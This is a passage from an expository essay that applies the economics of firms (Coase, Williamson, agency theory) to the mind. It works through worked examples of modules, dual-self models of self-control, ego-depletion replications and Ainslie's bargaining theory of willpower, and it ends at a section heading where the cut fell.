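Neither account requires opportunism between the parts. A company may keep its salesmen ignorant of a fault in its product so that they can praise it sincerely. The customers are the victims, and the salesmen may earn larger bonuses. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, the part of the mind with the false belief is in a similar position. One part withholds private information, which changes what another part does, but the whole person gains. Opportunism here would require the part that withholds the information to benefit at the person's expense.

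Modular theories allow for competition. Commenting on Kurzban's paper, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that modules compete for limited brain resources, citing the experiment in which people watching a video of a ball game fail to notice a gorilla in full view. But a module can lose this competition without another module cheating. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, reviewing Kurzban's book in the London Review of Books, described the modules of the more ambitious theories as "little homunculi who don't much talk to one another", which would give them little opportunity to mislead each other.

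In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) reject the concept of mental modules altogether. A related objection is that brain regions differ in what they can do and how they tend to respond, but this doesn't make them agents, and calling them agents doesn't improve our predictions. This objection seems right as a default, though the standard that Ågren and Patten set for genes suggests what would overturn it. A biologist who calls a gene selfish can restate the claim in terms of which copies spread. Someone who calls a brain module selfish should likewise be able to name a process that strengthens the module when it gains at other modules' expense.

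### One loss or several

Artificial neural networks make this easier to check, because their designers choose the process that strengthens each part. They usually train the whole network on one loss, a number that measures how badly it performed. An algorithm works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts the parameter in the direction that reduces it. For a component with parameters θ₁, the update is

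θ₁ ← θ₁ − *η* ∂*L*/∂θ₁

where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. Every other component follows the same rule with the same *L*. The rule contains no term for how much memory or influence a component obtains.

Suppose one component requests memory and another grants the full amount. The network performs best when the amount granted, *g*, is 2, so the loss is (*g* − 2)². If the first component starts by requesting 5, the loss is 9 and its slope is 6. With a step size of 0.1, the next request is 4.4, and further training brings it down to 2. The exaggerated request was only a mistake, and training corrected it.

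Now suppose the designer also rewards the requesting component for the memory it receives, so that its training minimises (*g* − 2)² − 2*g*. This loss is lowest at 3 units, so the component learns to request 3. If the granting component is still trained on the shared loss, it learns to grant one unit less than requested. The requesting component then learns to request 4, the granting component learns to subtract 2, and the requests keep growing unless large requests are penalised.

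In the same Edge talk, Haig described a similar pattern in pregnancy. He compared the hormones that a placenta releases into the mother's blood to junk mail, because the placenta makes them in huge quantities and they have relatively little effect. Between individuals with common interests, he said, an "intimate whisper" is enough. Researchers could look for the same sign inside a brain or a network. If signals between two parts keep growing while their effect stays the same, the parts may have separate payoffs.

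Components trained on a shared loss can still conflict, as the parts did in Livnat and Pippenger's model even though selection acted on the whole. Training may also leave a component with a target that matched the shared loss on the training examples but departs from it in new situations. Such a component could do a great deal of harm, but it would gain nothing from doing so. It would be badly matched to its surroundings, like hunger in a world where sugar is plentiful.

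Components again have separate payoffs when designers reward them individually and each adapts to increase its own reward. Chai's scheme, which allocates resources by measured contribution, could have this effect if modules learned to influence the measurement. Separate payoffs also return if a designer repeatedly copies the components that win the most resources and deletes the rest, because this would select for winning resources, much as natural selection favours genes that spread. If an engineer assembles a system from separately trained models, nothing in their training ensures that they share a goal.

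### Coordination among honest parts

If the parts share one goal, much of Williamson's argument no longer applies, but coordination can still be difficult. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study this problem. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group whose members share beliefs as well as interests. Team theorists study who should know what, and what rule each member should follow given what that member knows.

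In an invented example, one system controls an animal's eyes and another its hand. Each system detects whether its own best target is on the left or the right, but has no access to what the other detects. Each target is equally likely to be on either side, independently of the other. The animal gains 4 for each system that picks its own best side, and another 6 if both pick the same side. If each system follows its own information, the animal gains 8 + 3 = 11 on average. If the hand always copies the eyes, the eyes are right every time and the hand half the time, for an average of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. One system should therefore lead, even though neither would ever give false information. If the bonus for agreement were only 2, the animal would average 9 with independent choices and 8 with copying, so each system should decide for itself.

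If the parts of a mind share goals and beliefs, the part that leads doesn't need the power to overrule the others. The hand has the same goal as the eyes, so a message is enough to coordinate them. Parts with the same goal can disagree only if their beliefs differ, because they may then expect different actions to achieve it.

In 1996, Kathleen Conner and C. K. Prahalad built a theory of the firm on honest disagreement. People cannot absorb everything their partners know, so two independent traders may have to spend time persuading each other before they can act. An employee can instead act on his manager's judgement without first learning the reasons for it. This saves time when the manager knows better, but it wastes the employee's knowledge when he is the better judge.

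An honest contractor could also promise to follow instructions, which would give the same saving without employment. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of why firms exist, but it matters less for minds. There we want to know whether one part's decision takes effect, and a part that always defers has accepted an authority, whatever we call the arrangement.

Simon argued in 1991 that economists underestimated loyalty. Employees often identify with an organisation and adopt its aims, which helps explain why they do more than any contract could force them to. Training on a shared loss gives components something like this loyalty from the start. But Simon thought that identification also affects what people notice, because an organisation surrounds its members with its information and its ways of seeing a problem. Departments can therefore misunderstand each other even when they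 are all loyal to the organisation.

Harm (2007), in *Communications Costs and Authority*, asks why two firms that merge to avoid hold-up should have one manager instead of two. He argues that Williamson's theory explains the merger but not the single manager. Similarly, the parts of a mind may share one body, but this does not explain why they should have a single controller.

Harm's answer starts from how people classify what they observe. Each person divides possible outcomes into categories and treats everything within a category as equivalent. Someone who needs to distinguish many kinds of snow will have fine categories for it, while someone who never sees snow may have none. Refining categories takes effort, so members of a team with a common mission can look at the same facts and still disagree about what to do. Giving one of them authority takes less effort than teaching everyone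 to see the problem the same way. But their disagreement also makes it hard to choose a leader, because each candidate has views that the others reject.

Foss and Weber (2016), in *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, go further and treat bounded rationality as a source of transaction costs in its own right. They distinguish three kinds of conflict that need no dishonesty:

- Conflicts of interpretation arise when groups understand the same thing differently. In one drug company, "PC" could mean a placebo control, preclinical work, a personal computer or political correctness, depending on the department.
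- Conflicts over roles arise when two groups each believe a task is theirs. The print and digital units of the *New York Times* both thought they controlled the pricing of its iPad edition.
- Conflicts of evaluation arise when people overrate their own contribution or their group's compared with others'.

Brain regions could plausibly misread each other's signals or send conflicting commands to the same muscles, but it's harder to see what would correspond to wounded pride. Foss and Weber also argue that a hierarchy can make some of these conflicts worse. They expect firms organised around temporary projects to have the fewest conflicts of interpretation and the most conflicts over roles. The article draws these propositions from research in psychology and does not test them.

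Their predictions about asset specificity are more awkward for Williamson's theory when we apply it to minds. They predict that honest conflict inside a firm will increase when only one side has made a specific investment, and decrease when both have. If the same holds in a brain, two regions that have each learned the other's code should misunderstand each other less. In the example of hunger and thirst, bargaining became harder as the drives grew more dependent on each other. Between honest drives that have adapted to each other, it might become easier, and the drives that depend on each other most would have the least need for an arbiter.

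### What the arbiter cannot take in

Bounded rationality also limits the arbiter. An arbiter that had to learn everything the parts know before each decision would repeat most of their work. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies a team in which a central manager allocates resources using full information, while local managers make their own decisions using only local information. A mind could divide its work similarly. The arbiter might decide how much attention vision gets without deciding how the visual system should use it.

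Even allocating attention may require more information than an arbiter can read in time. Suppose ten modules each compute the value of one possible action, and these values are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100. An arbiter with time to examine only three picks the best of those three, which is worth 75 on average. Instead, each module could send a signal whose strength matches the value of its action, and the strongest signal could trigger its action directly. This would select the best of all ten, worth about 91 on average, and no central part would have to evaluate the options.

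The contest works only if the modules are honest and use the same scale. If each exaggerated so much that the strength of its signal was unrelated to the value of its action, the winning action would be worth only 50 on average. An arbiter that checked three of the values itself would do better, even though it ignored the other seven.

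## Does self-control work like management in a firm?

Some economists have modelled self-control as a far-sighted superior managing short-sighted subordinates inside one person. They drew less on Coase and Williamson than on agency theory, which studies how an employer (the principal) can get an employee (the agent) to serve interests the employee does not share. Agency theory usually starts with an employer already in charge, whereas Coase asked why there is one. These models may therefore describe how people manage themselves but not why a mind would have a manager.

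### The planner and the doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, treat a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. The doer in period *t* controls that period's spending, *c*ₜ, and gets utility *Z*ₜ(*c*ₜ), which always rises with spending, though by less and less. No doer cares about the others. The planner spends nothing itself and has preferences over how well all the doers fare:

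*V*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₙ)

The doers conflict because they share a budget. Leaving interest aside, their total spending cannot exceed lifetime income, *Y*:

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *Y*

If nothing restrains the first doer, it borrows against all future income and spends *Y* at once.

The planner can change the doers' incentives or restrict their choices. It changes incentives by making spending less enjoyable, for instance through guilt, until the doer prefers to stop before the money runs out. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt also lowers the doer's total enjoyment. The planner restricts choices through rules, which limit how much the doer can spend but don't make spending less enjoyable. An annuity that pays a fixed sum each year is a strict rule, and a ban on borrowing is a looser one.

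Suppose, with invented numbers, that two doers share 200 and the planner adds up their utilities. A doer that spends *c* gets a utility of 20√*c*, minus *θc* if the planner imposes guilt of strength *θ*. Without control, the first doer spends everything and the total utility is 283. A rule that limits the first doer to 100 gives each doer a utility of 200, for a total of 400. With guilt alone, the planner does best by setting *θ* at about 1.6. The first doer then spends 40 and the second 160, but guilt removes half of the first doer's enjoyment and the total is only 316. The shortfall of 84 compared with the rule corresponds to what economists call agency costs, the profit a firm loses because its employees do not share the owner's aims.

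### The banker's choice between rules and discretion

The rule is clearly better in this example because the planner knows in advance how much each doer should spend. Shefrin and Thaler use the example of a banker to show what can be lost by following a rule. A computer program scores each loan applicant's risk of default, and an interview picks up things the form misses. The banker holds interviews because the extra accuracy is worth more than his time. He then hires an employee who is just as good at judging applicants. Because the employee does not keep the profits, he or she may become careless, lazy or dishonest, so the banker may do better to drop the interviews and rely on the score.

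He can also choose something in between, and Shefrin and Thaler argue that savers use much the same methods.

| Method | In the bank | In saving |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Re-interview a sample of applicants | Keep a record of spending |
| Persuasion | Share profits so that staff identify with the bank | Come to see saving as good in itself |
| Strict rule | Lend by the score alone | Join a compulsory pension and never borrow |
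| Discretion within a range | Let staff decide borderline scores | Save at least a fixed share of income |
| Discretion over some decisions only | Take loans to relatives out of the employee's hands | Stop using credit cards |

Like incomplete contracts, strict rules work badly when something unexpected happens. A saver could allow exceptions for emergencies, but the doer would then have to judge what counts as an emergency, and the rule would lose much of its value.

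The planner also has less authority than the banker. A rule has to start in some period, and the doer in that period controls the spending, so that doer has to agree to the rule. Shefrin and Thaler note that some Christmas clubs, which hold people's savings until the holiday, offered a free gift for joining, which is more an inducement to the doer than an order.

For many years Christmas clubs paid no interest, so ordinary savings accounts looked better in every way. People may have joined the clubs because a savings plan spared them from deciding each month. That explanation involves only a saving in transaction costs, with no conflict inside the person. Shefrin and Thaler reply that people who joined for this reason would expect to save the same amount as before, but that people join such plans expecting to save more.

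Their evidence on pensions is weaker. They predicted that people with a compulsory pension would cut their other saving by less than standard theory implied. In a 1965 study, Philip Cagan found that American households with pensions saved 17.6 per cent of their income in total, against 11.4 per cent for those without. Pension contributions explained only about half of the difference. Alicia Munnell reanalysed the same survey and found no significant difference in saving outside the pension. Her result still fits the prediction, but keen savers may choose employers who offer pensions, and neither study ruled that out.

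### One optimisation or a fight for control

*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) describes self-control as a game between a patient long-run self and a series of impulsive short-run selves. The long-run self moves first and can change what the short-run self prefers, at some loss of utility. The short-run self then takes the action it now likes best. Because this response is entirely predictable, the long-run self can work out how to bring about each action with the least loss and compare the results. The game therefore reduces to one decision-maker choosing an action and accepting the loss of utility from the self-control it requires.

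Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, write this as choosing spending, *c*ₜ, to maximise the sum over all periods of

*δ*ᵗ⁻¹[*u*(*c*ₜ) − *g*(*u*(*x*ₜ) − *u*(*c*ₜ))]

Here *x*ₜ is the cash within reach, *δ* is the weight on each later period relative to the one before, and *g* is the cost of self-control, which depends on the difference between the utility of spending all the cash and the utility of what the person spends. If people decide how much cash to carry before anything tempts them, and nothing unexpected happens, they can take the right amount, spend it all and incur no self-control cost. The long-run self is then like a head office that controls a department through its budget.

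Suppose a man at a party would get 10 units of benefit tonight from staying late and 6 from going home, and that going home would bring him another 9 tomorrow. His short-run self counts only tonight's benefit, so it would give up 4 units by going home. If self-control reduces his benefit by 1 unit for each unit given up, going home is worth 6 + 9 − 4 = 11, more than the 10 from staying.

Fudenberg and Levine think the cost is convex, meaning that each further unit of restraint costs more than the last. Suppose *d* units of restraint cost *d*²/4. Going home takes 4 units, which still cost 4 on their own. But if the man is also trying not to insult his boss, that takes 2 units and costs 1. Doing both takes 6 units and costs 9, so going home now adds 8 to his costs. Going home is worth only 7 to him, so he stays. A demanding mental task could have the same effect as holding back the insult.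 Oddly, the costs in this model compound only if both acts of restraint fall in the same period, so even a tiny delay between them could change his decision. Fudenberg and Levine later revised the model in *Timing and Self-Control* to remove this problem.

A man with no inner selves would behave the same way if he assigned a value of 11 to going home and 10 to staying. Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, notes that single-self models can reproduce the choices in the planner–doer model, Fudenberg and Levine's model and several others. Behaviour that fits these dual-self models is therefore poor evidence that a person has an inner manager.

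Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, keep the planner and the doer but take away the planner's authority. Both spend effort to win control of the action, much as lobbyists compete to influence a government, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. At the party, tonight's enjoyment is 10 if the man stays and 6 if he goes home, so the doer gains 4 by winning. The planner gives equal weight to tonight's enjoyment and long-run value, so it values going home at 6 + 15 = 21 and staying at 10 + 10 = 20, and gains only 1 by winning. In equilibrium, each side's effort is proportional to what it stands to gain, so the doer wins four times out of five. The man's expected long-run value is one fifth of 15 plus four fifths of 10, which is 11.

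This is the same 11 as in the first version of the party, where self-control cost 1 per unit. Bénabou and Pycia proved that the match holds for a class of preferences that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had used to describe temptation. In both versions, the man should be willing to give up as much as 4 for a friend's firm promise to drive him home early. Yet with a manager he always leaves and finds it a strain, and with a contest he leaves one night in five. We can't tell which of these is going on inside people from how much they will give up to avoid temptation. How often they give in could help, and so could their response to cues. If the smell of food made the doer's effort count double, the odds of giving in would rise from 4:1 to 8:1.

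### Managers who cannot see what their agents know

In all these models, the superior knows everything the subordinate knows. In the model by Brocas and Carrillo, as we saw earlier, it does not. A person works and consumes in each of two periods, and the short-sighted agent in the first period maximises

*θ*₁*u*(*c*₁) − *n*₁

where *c*₁ is consumption, *n*₁ is work and *θ*₁ is how much consumption matters today. The principal wants the largest total for both periods, but only the agent knows *θ*₁.

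If the principal knew *θ*₁, it would match consumption to the need and require as much work as possible in the first period, because savings earn interest. Without that knowledge, this plan fails because the agent would always claim that its need was high, since it could consume more today without giving up anything until tomorrow. The principal therefore has to impose a rule that Brocas and Carrillo describe as "work more today if you want to consume more today". Suppose a treat is worth one hour of work on an ordinary day and three hours on a day of real need. If each treat requires two extra hours, the agent will take it only on days of real need. The drawback is that the person works two hours less on ordinary days than the principal would like. In the second period the principal imposes no rule beyond the budget, because there is no later period for the agent to neglect.

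When the agent overvalues a tempting good, the best rule is instead a cap on consumption, which Brocas and Carrillo phrase as "consume what you want, just don't abuse". Suppose the right amount of a food is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on a hunger that only the agent can sense, and the agent always wants 2 more than the right amount. If the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, the best cap is 8, because the cap restricts the agent only when the right amount is above 6, and the right amount averages 8 in those cases. Below the cap, the principal tolerates the extra 2 because it cannot tell greed from hunger.

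Similar reasoning explains the caps in Alonso and colleagues' model of a central executive. This coordinator knows the needs of the system that controls movement, but not those of the two systems that handle cognitive tasks. At the best caps, one more unit of resources would do as much good, on average, in a cognitive system that has hit its cap as in the movement system.

For example, suppose each cognitive system needs between 0 and 30 units, with all amounts equally likely, and the movement system can use the whole supply. Losses are again the square of the shortfall. If both cognitive systems need a lot, the best cap for each is 6 units. A system that reaches this cap needs 18 units on average, so it is 12 short on average, and the movement system is short by 6 + 6 = 12. If one cognitive system needs only 3 units, the best cap for the other rises to 8. The system that reaches this higher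 cap is 11 short on average, and the movement system is short by 3 + 8 = 11.

In one of Alonso and colleagues' examples, the best rule performs about 20 per cent worse than a coordinator that knows every need, and giving one system first claim on the resources performs about 60 per cent worse. The rule also predicts that people will do easy tasks perfectly even when doing several at once. For example, if both cognitive systems need 5, each gets 5 under the rule. A fully informed coordinator would spread the shortage and leave all three systems about 3.3 short.

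Alonso and colleagues also ask whether one system should handle both cognitive tasks. A merged system has information about the needs of both and divides its allowance well between them, but it doesn't account for how badly the movement system might need the same resources. Separate systems give the coordinator more information, because each stops drawing resources when it has enough. They find that merging works better when the cognitive tasks matter little compared with movement, and that separation works better when they matter a lot. This compares two ways of organising a brain, but both have a coordinator at the top.

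### Temptation, tiredness and brain scans

In 1999, Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin tested how mental effort affects temptation. They asked 165 students to memorise a two-digit or seven-digit number and, while remembering it, to choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Among students who saw the real food, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 per cent of those remembering two. The difference was much smaller when students saw only photographs.

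Fudenberg and Levine can explain this result with a convex cost of self-control, but it does not require a manager. Students who were remembering a long number may have given less thought to their health. In Bénabou and Pycia's contest, the number could have weakened the planner's effort.

Ego depletion is the related claim that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that people who have just resisted one temptation do worse on the next task. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, some hungry students had to eat radishes and leave a plate of chocolates alone. They gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the chocolates kept going for about 19. In a 2010 review of 198 tests, the average effect was 0.62 standard deviations.

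Large replications found almost no effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021, a project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people found 0.06. Neither result differed reliably from zero. Baumeister and others objected that the task in the 2016 project was a poor way to tire people's self-control, but Kathleen Vohs, a long-standing proponent of the theory, led the 2021 project.

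These failures matter for the models because Fudenberg and Levine cited ego depletion in support of convex costs, and Alonso and colleagues used the theory that self-control runs on blood glucose to illustrate competition for resources. The cake experiment is different because the students had to remember the number while choosing a dessert. Attention could be limited at any one moment even if willpower does not run down with use.

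Economists also looked for the planner and the doer in the brain. Brocas and Carrillo based their two systems on a 2004 study in which Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier gift vouchers and larger, later ones. Several areas linked to reward were more active when one of the vouchers was available that day. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex responded regardless of the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. David Laibson, one of McClure's co-authors, described this two-system view for general readers in Harvard Gazette's *Of two minds* (2010). In his account, the prefrontal cortex treats tomorrow much like today.

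Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation in 2007. They scanned ten people who chose between $20 immediately and larger sums after delays of up to 180 days, and used each person's choices to work out what the delayed sums were worth to them. Activity in the reward areas closely tracked that valuation. If these areas belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen more steeply with delay than the person's valuation did. The result suggests that the same areas represent the value of both immediate and delayed rewards.

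Later work is also consistent with a single valuation that other parts of the brain can influence. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned the brains of 37 dieters as they chose foods. Activity in one prefrontal area tracked the value of the food to the dieter, and in dieters with good self-control it reflected health as well as taste. A second prefrontal area was more active when dieters restrained themselves, and seemed to influence the first. *Value computation and modulation* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2021) bases a model on these findings. In it, one system computes a value, and a second can adjust that value, with a penalty for doing so, but doesn't pursue a rival plan of its own.

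In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although their ratings of the rewards' attractiveness did not change. This is close to the earlier test for an arbiter, in which changing its output alters the action while the competing signals stay the same. The region evidently helps people act on their judgement when an immediate reward is available, but the experiment does not show that it has preferences of its own or that it settles other kinds of conflict. *From Dual Systems to Dual Function* argues more generally that divisions such as "impulsive" and "reflective" describe functions, and that we should not assign them to particular brain structures.

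### Where does the manager come from?

Most of these models assume that there is a manager. Shefrin and Thaler added a planner to an earlier model by Robert Strotz, which they interpreted as having only doers. They also had to assume that the planner's preferences were the right ones. If a man prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner, he has no obvious reason to let the afternoon preference win, unless he knows, for example, that hunger always makes him order more than he can eat. A firm's owner can justify giving orders by citing ownership, but the planner has no comparable justification.

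In slides from 2005, Brocas and Carrillo cited neuroscience in support of conflict and hidden information within the brain, but listed the vertical hierarchy as a modelling choice with "no evidence yet". Alonso and colleagues take the brain's architecture as given and accept that some other process might do the coordinator's job. They also assume, for simplicity, that coordination uses none of the scarce resources, though they acknowledge that the evidence suggests otherwise. Coase's marginal rule depends on the resources that management uses. If a model assumes management uses none, we can use it to work out how a manager should behave, but not whether the mind would do better without one.

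*The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain* (2018) offers more of an explanation by treating evolution as the principal, which gives people both biased desires and a limited ability to resist them. But to explain an arbiter the way Coase explained the firm, we would also need to know how well the parts could do without one.

In the example with two doers and a budget of 200, a planner that can use only guilt raises total utility from 283 to 316. If the doers were completely selfish, as this comparison assumes, the planner would seem to be justified as long as its upkeep reduced the total by less than 33. But the doers in Strotz's model care somewhat about each other. If the first doer gave the second's utility half the weight of its own, it would spend 160 and leave 40, for a total of 379 without a planner. A planner that relied on guilt and got 316 would then be worse than none. One that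 could impose the ideal rule and get 400 would be worth having only if its upkeep reduced the total by less than 21.

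## Can interests within a person keep order by bargaining alone?

George Ainslie thinks people can control themselves without any inner manager. In his theory, which he calls picoeconomics, a person is a population of competing interests, and whichever option promises the most reward at a given moment wins. In his 2003 talk *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, he compared the self to Adam Smith's invisible hand and the will to the "will" of nations, which can keep agreements even though no world government enforces them.

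Interests bargain only in a figurative sense. When a person's interest in smoking bargains with her interest in health, she is predicting what she will want later, and the prediction affects what she does now.

### Preferences that reverse with time

The theory starts from how delay reduces the value of a reward. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses the formula

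*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

where *A* is what the reward would be worth immediately, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Let *k* be 1 per day. A reward of 60 now is worth 60, and a reward of 100 tomorrow is worth 100/2 = 50, so the person takes the 60. Two days earlier, the same rewards were worth 60/3 = 20 and 100/4 = 25, and she planned to wait for the 100. She has changed her mind without learning anything new.

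Economists usually assume exponential discounting instead, in which each day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. If that fraction is one half, the rewards are again worth 60 and 50 today, but two days earlier they were worth 15 and 12.5. The person preferred the 60 all along, so there is no change of mind to guard against.

Ainslie has offered rooms full of people an imaginary choice between $100 now and $200 in three years (quoted in Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*). More than half usually take the $100. When he moves both payments six years further away, nearly everyone prefers the $200. Animals reverse their preferences too, and some act to prevent it. *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (Ainslie 2009) describes an experiment in which pigeons could peck a red key to get a small amount of food quickly, or leave it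 alone to get a larger amount later. Some learned to peck a green key beforehand, and its only effect was to stop the red key from appearing.

The exact curve is less certain. In some studies of financial decisions, an exponential curve fits about half of adults better than a hyperbolic one, though Ainslie thinks they have learned to compensate for steeper curves they were born with. In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, the philosopher and economist Don Ross (2021) offers another explanation, that animals may take what is in front of them because the future is uncertain. A bee that skips the nearest flowers for a richer patch over the hill may find a wasp there. Ainslie replies that animals also show hyperbolic discounting in repeated trials where the delays differ by only seconds. His account of self-control requires that preferences reverse, but the reversals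 can have different causes.

### Choosing several days at once

Suppose the person faces the same choice every two days and could settle several of these choices together. The small rewards would arrive on days 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the large ones on days 1, 3, 5 and so on. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, call this bundling, and describe an additive model in which a bundle is worth the sum of its discounted rewards. With *k* still at 1, the sums today are:

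| Choices in the bundle | Always take the 60 | Always wait for the 100 | Take the 60 today, then always wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | 85 |
| 3 | 92 | 91.7 | 101.7 |
| 4 | 100.6 | 104.2 | 114.2 |

In a bundle of three, the small rewards are still worth slightly more in total than the large ones, but in a bundle of four the large ones are worth more. Hyperbolic curves fall steeply at first and then flatten, so only the first small reward gets the full benefit of being immediate. With the exponential curve, bundling would change nothing, because waiting would always be worth five sixths as much as giving in.

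Bundling choices can favor waiting even without a hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose someone halves the value of everything that is not immediate but doesn't discount it any further. Offered 60 now or 100 later, she takes the 60, because the later reward is worth only 50 to her now. If she bundles two such choices, she prefers to wait, because the smaller rewards are worth 90 in total (60 plus 30) and the larger ones 100 (50 plus 50). Ainslie objects that this person barely distinguishes next week from next year, and he thinks people have to learn that kind of patience.

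Bundling cannot be the whole explanation, as the last column of the table shows. Taking the 60 today and waiting every time after that is always worth 10 more than waiting every time. A person who merely prefers a sober life to a drunken one would therefore drink tonight and resolve to stop tomorrow, then do the same the next day.

### How a rule enforces itself

Ainslie's solution is that people treat what they do today as evidence of what they will do later. He calls this recursive self-prediction, because each prediction affects the next choice, which then affects the next prediction. A dieter who eats one chocolate gains no noticeable weight, but she may stop believing that she will keep to the diet. A personal rule, such as never drinking before dinner, defines which choices count as evidence.

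We can calculate from the example how strong this effect has to be. With four choices in view, waiting at all three later ones is worth 54.2 today and giving in at all three is worth 40.6, a difference of 13.6. Giving in today gains her 10, so she does better to wait only if a lapse today would reduce her chance of waiting at each later choice by more than about 74 percentage points. A rule is easier to keep when more later choices depend on it. With ten choices in view, the difference rises to 28.5, and a fall of just over 35 points is enough to make waiting better.

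A thought experiment by Ainslie's collaborator John Monterosso isolates the same effect. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight, so she has no reason to refuse a cigarette tonight. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke after today, tonight's cigarette is harmless and she again has no reason to refuse it. Refusing makes sense only if it could affect what she does later.

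Ainslie compares this situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the original, two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. If they expect to face this choice many times, each may stay silent to preserve the other's cooperation. Likewise, a person gains 10 by giving in on any one day, but wants herself to wait on all the other days. Her rule is a self-enforcing agreement, one that holds because each side would lose more by ending it than by keeping it. Ainslie thinks countries have avoided using nuclear weapons for the same reason, since each expects that one use would lead to more.

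Such an agreement works only if the person does not know which choice will be the last. If she knew that only three choices remained, the rule would fail, because three choices taken together favour giving in. At the choice before those three, she would have no future cooperation to protect, so she would give in then as well, and by the same reasoning at every earlier choice back to the first day. Paying a supplier a premium for honesty fails in the same way when both sides know which deal is the last.

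### Experiments on students, smokers and rats

In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on undergraduates. They first used an auction to find the smallest early payment each student preferred to a larger, later one. The students then faced five such choices, a week apart. Some made each choice as it came, and others had to make all five at the start. Students who chose all five together were far more likely to take the larger payments. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

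This result supports the additive model but not self-prediction, because the students who chose all at once could not change their minds later. A third group, which is more relevant to self-prediction, was free to choose each week, but the experimenters told these students that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. They were more patient than the students who chose weekly without being told this, but less patient than those who chose all at once. Since the experimenters had more or less told them to see the first choice as a precedent, we can't be sure how often people do so unprompted.

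Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues used a similar design in 2010, with four choices two weeks apart. Smokers, but not non-smokers, became more patient when they had to choose all at once, and also when they heard the suggestion. Ainslie, one of the experimenters, suggests that the non-smokers were already controlling their impulses, which is possible but was not the prediction. Three of the four bundling experiments in the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found an effect.

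People are also more patient about large sums than small ones, and five payments add up to more than one. This could explain some of the results with people but probably not those with rats, since Ainslie notes that researchers have found this effect of size only in humans. In 2003, he and Monterosso let rats choose between a small amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later. The rats waited more often when one choice settled the next three trials than when they chose trial by trial. So bundling can work without any understanding of rules, but the rats had no rule that they could be tempted to break just once.

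### Can a later self punish an earlier one?

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that the comparison between a person's successive selves and the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fails, because a later self cannot retaliate against an earlier one. If a suspect confesses, the other suspect may punish him in the next round. If a man drinks on Monday, his Tuesday self may be angry but cannot punish his Monday self.

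Ainslie (2021) accepts this but thinks a loss of confidence serves the same purpose. *Willpower with and without effort* argues that a past lapse is evidence that future selves will not cooperate, which gives the person less reason to cooperate now. It illustrates this with a game in which people in a room take turns choosing between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everyone. With 30 players, each gets $3 if all choose the ten cents and $1 if all choose the dollar. Nobody can punish anyone who has already played. A player who chooses the ten cents gives up 90 cents, so the choice pays only if it leads more than nine later players to do the same.

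Scott-Kakures presses a related worry of Bratman's, that having abstained yesterday gives me evidence that I will abstain today, but not obviously a reason to. If the drinker lapses on Monday and no longer believes in his rule, he has less to lose by drinking on Tuesday, because breaking the rule again does little further harm to his expectations. The lapse has changed his incentives, much as a rumour about a bank gives each depositor a reason to withdraw. But this happens only if he expects one lapse to lead to more. Someone who expected to recover from every lapse would have equally consistent beliefs, and less reason to resist the first drink. Bargaining can therefore produce order given the right expectations, but doesn't guarantee it. Ainslie acknowledges that on his theory we cannot predict a person's choices from the rewards alone, which also makes the theory difficult to test.

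The evidence that people's expectations work this way is suggestive. Recovering alcoholics, dieters and smokers often lose control after one slip. Physical effects alone don't seem to explain this, because drinkers in a 1977 experiment craved alcohol when they believed they had just had some, whether or not they had. But they may have craved more because they expected to feel drunk, not because they had lost faith in a resolution. A 2019 experiment went against Ainslie. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart and forecast how much they would do. They showed little awareness that their first performance helped predict their second. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they had no rule at stake.

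Sam Maglio and Hal Hershfield, commenting on Ainslie's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, point out that the bargain leaves out the smoker who gets lung cancer at seventy. He bears the results of thousands of earlier choices but can no longer make any of them. They compare this future self to the recipient in a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other takes what is left. Ainslie (2021) answers in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* that they merge many future selves into one and so overlook the sequence of choices that makes bargaining possible. Even so, the seventy-year-old cannot refuse the deal. His interests count only as far as the younger smoker cares about them, so this part of the arrangement is not a market in the sense used here.

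### What rules cost

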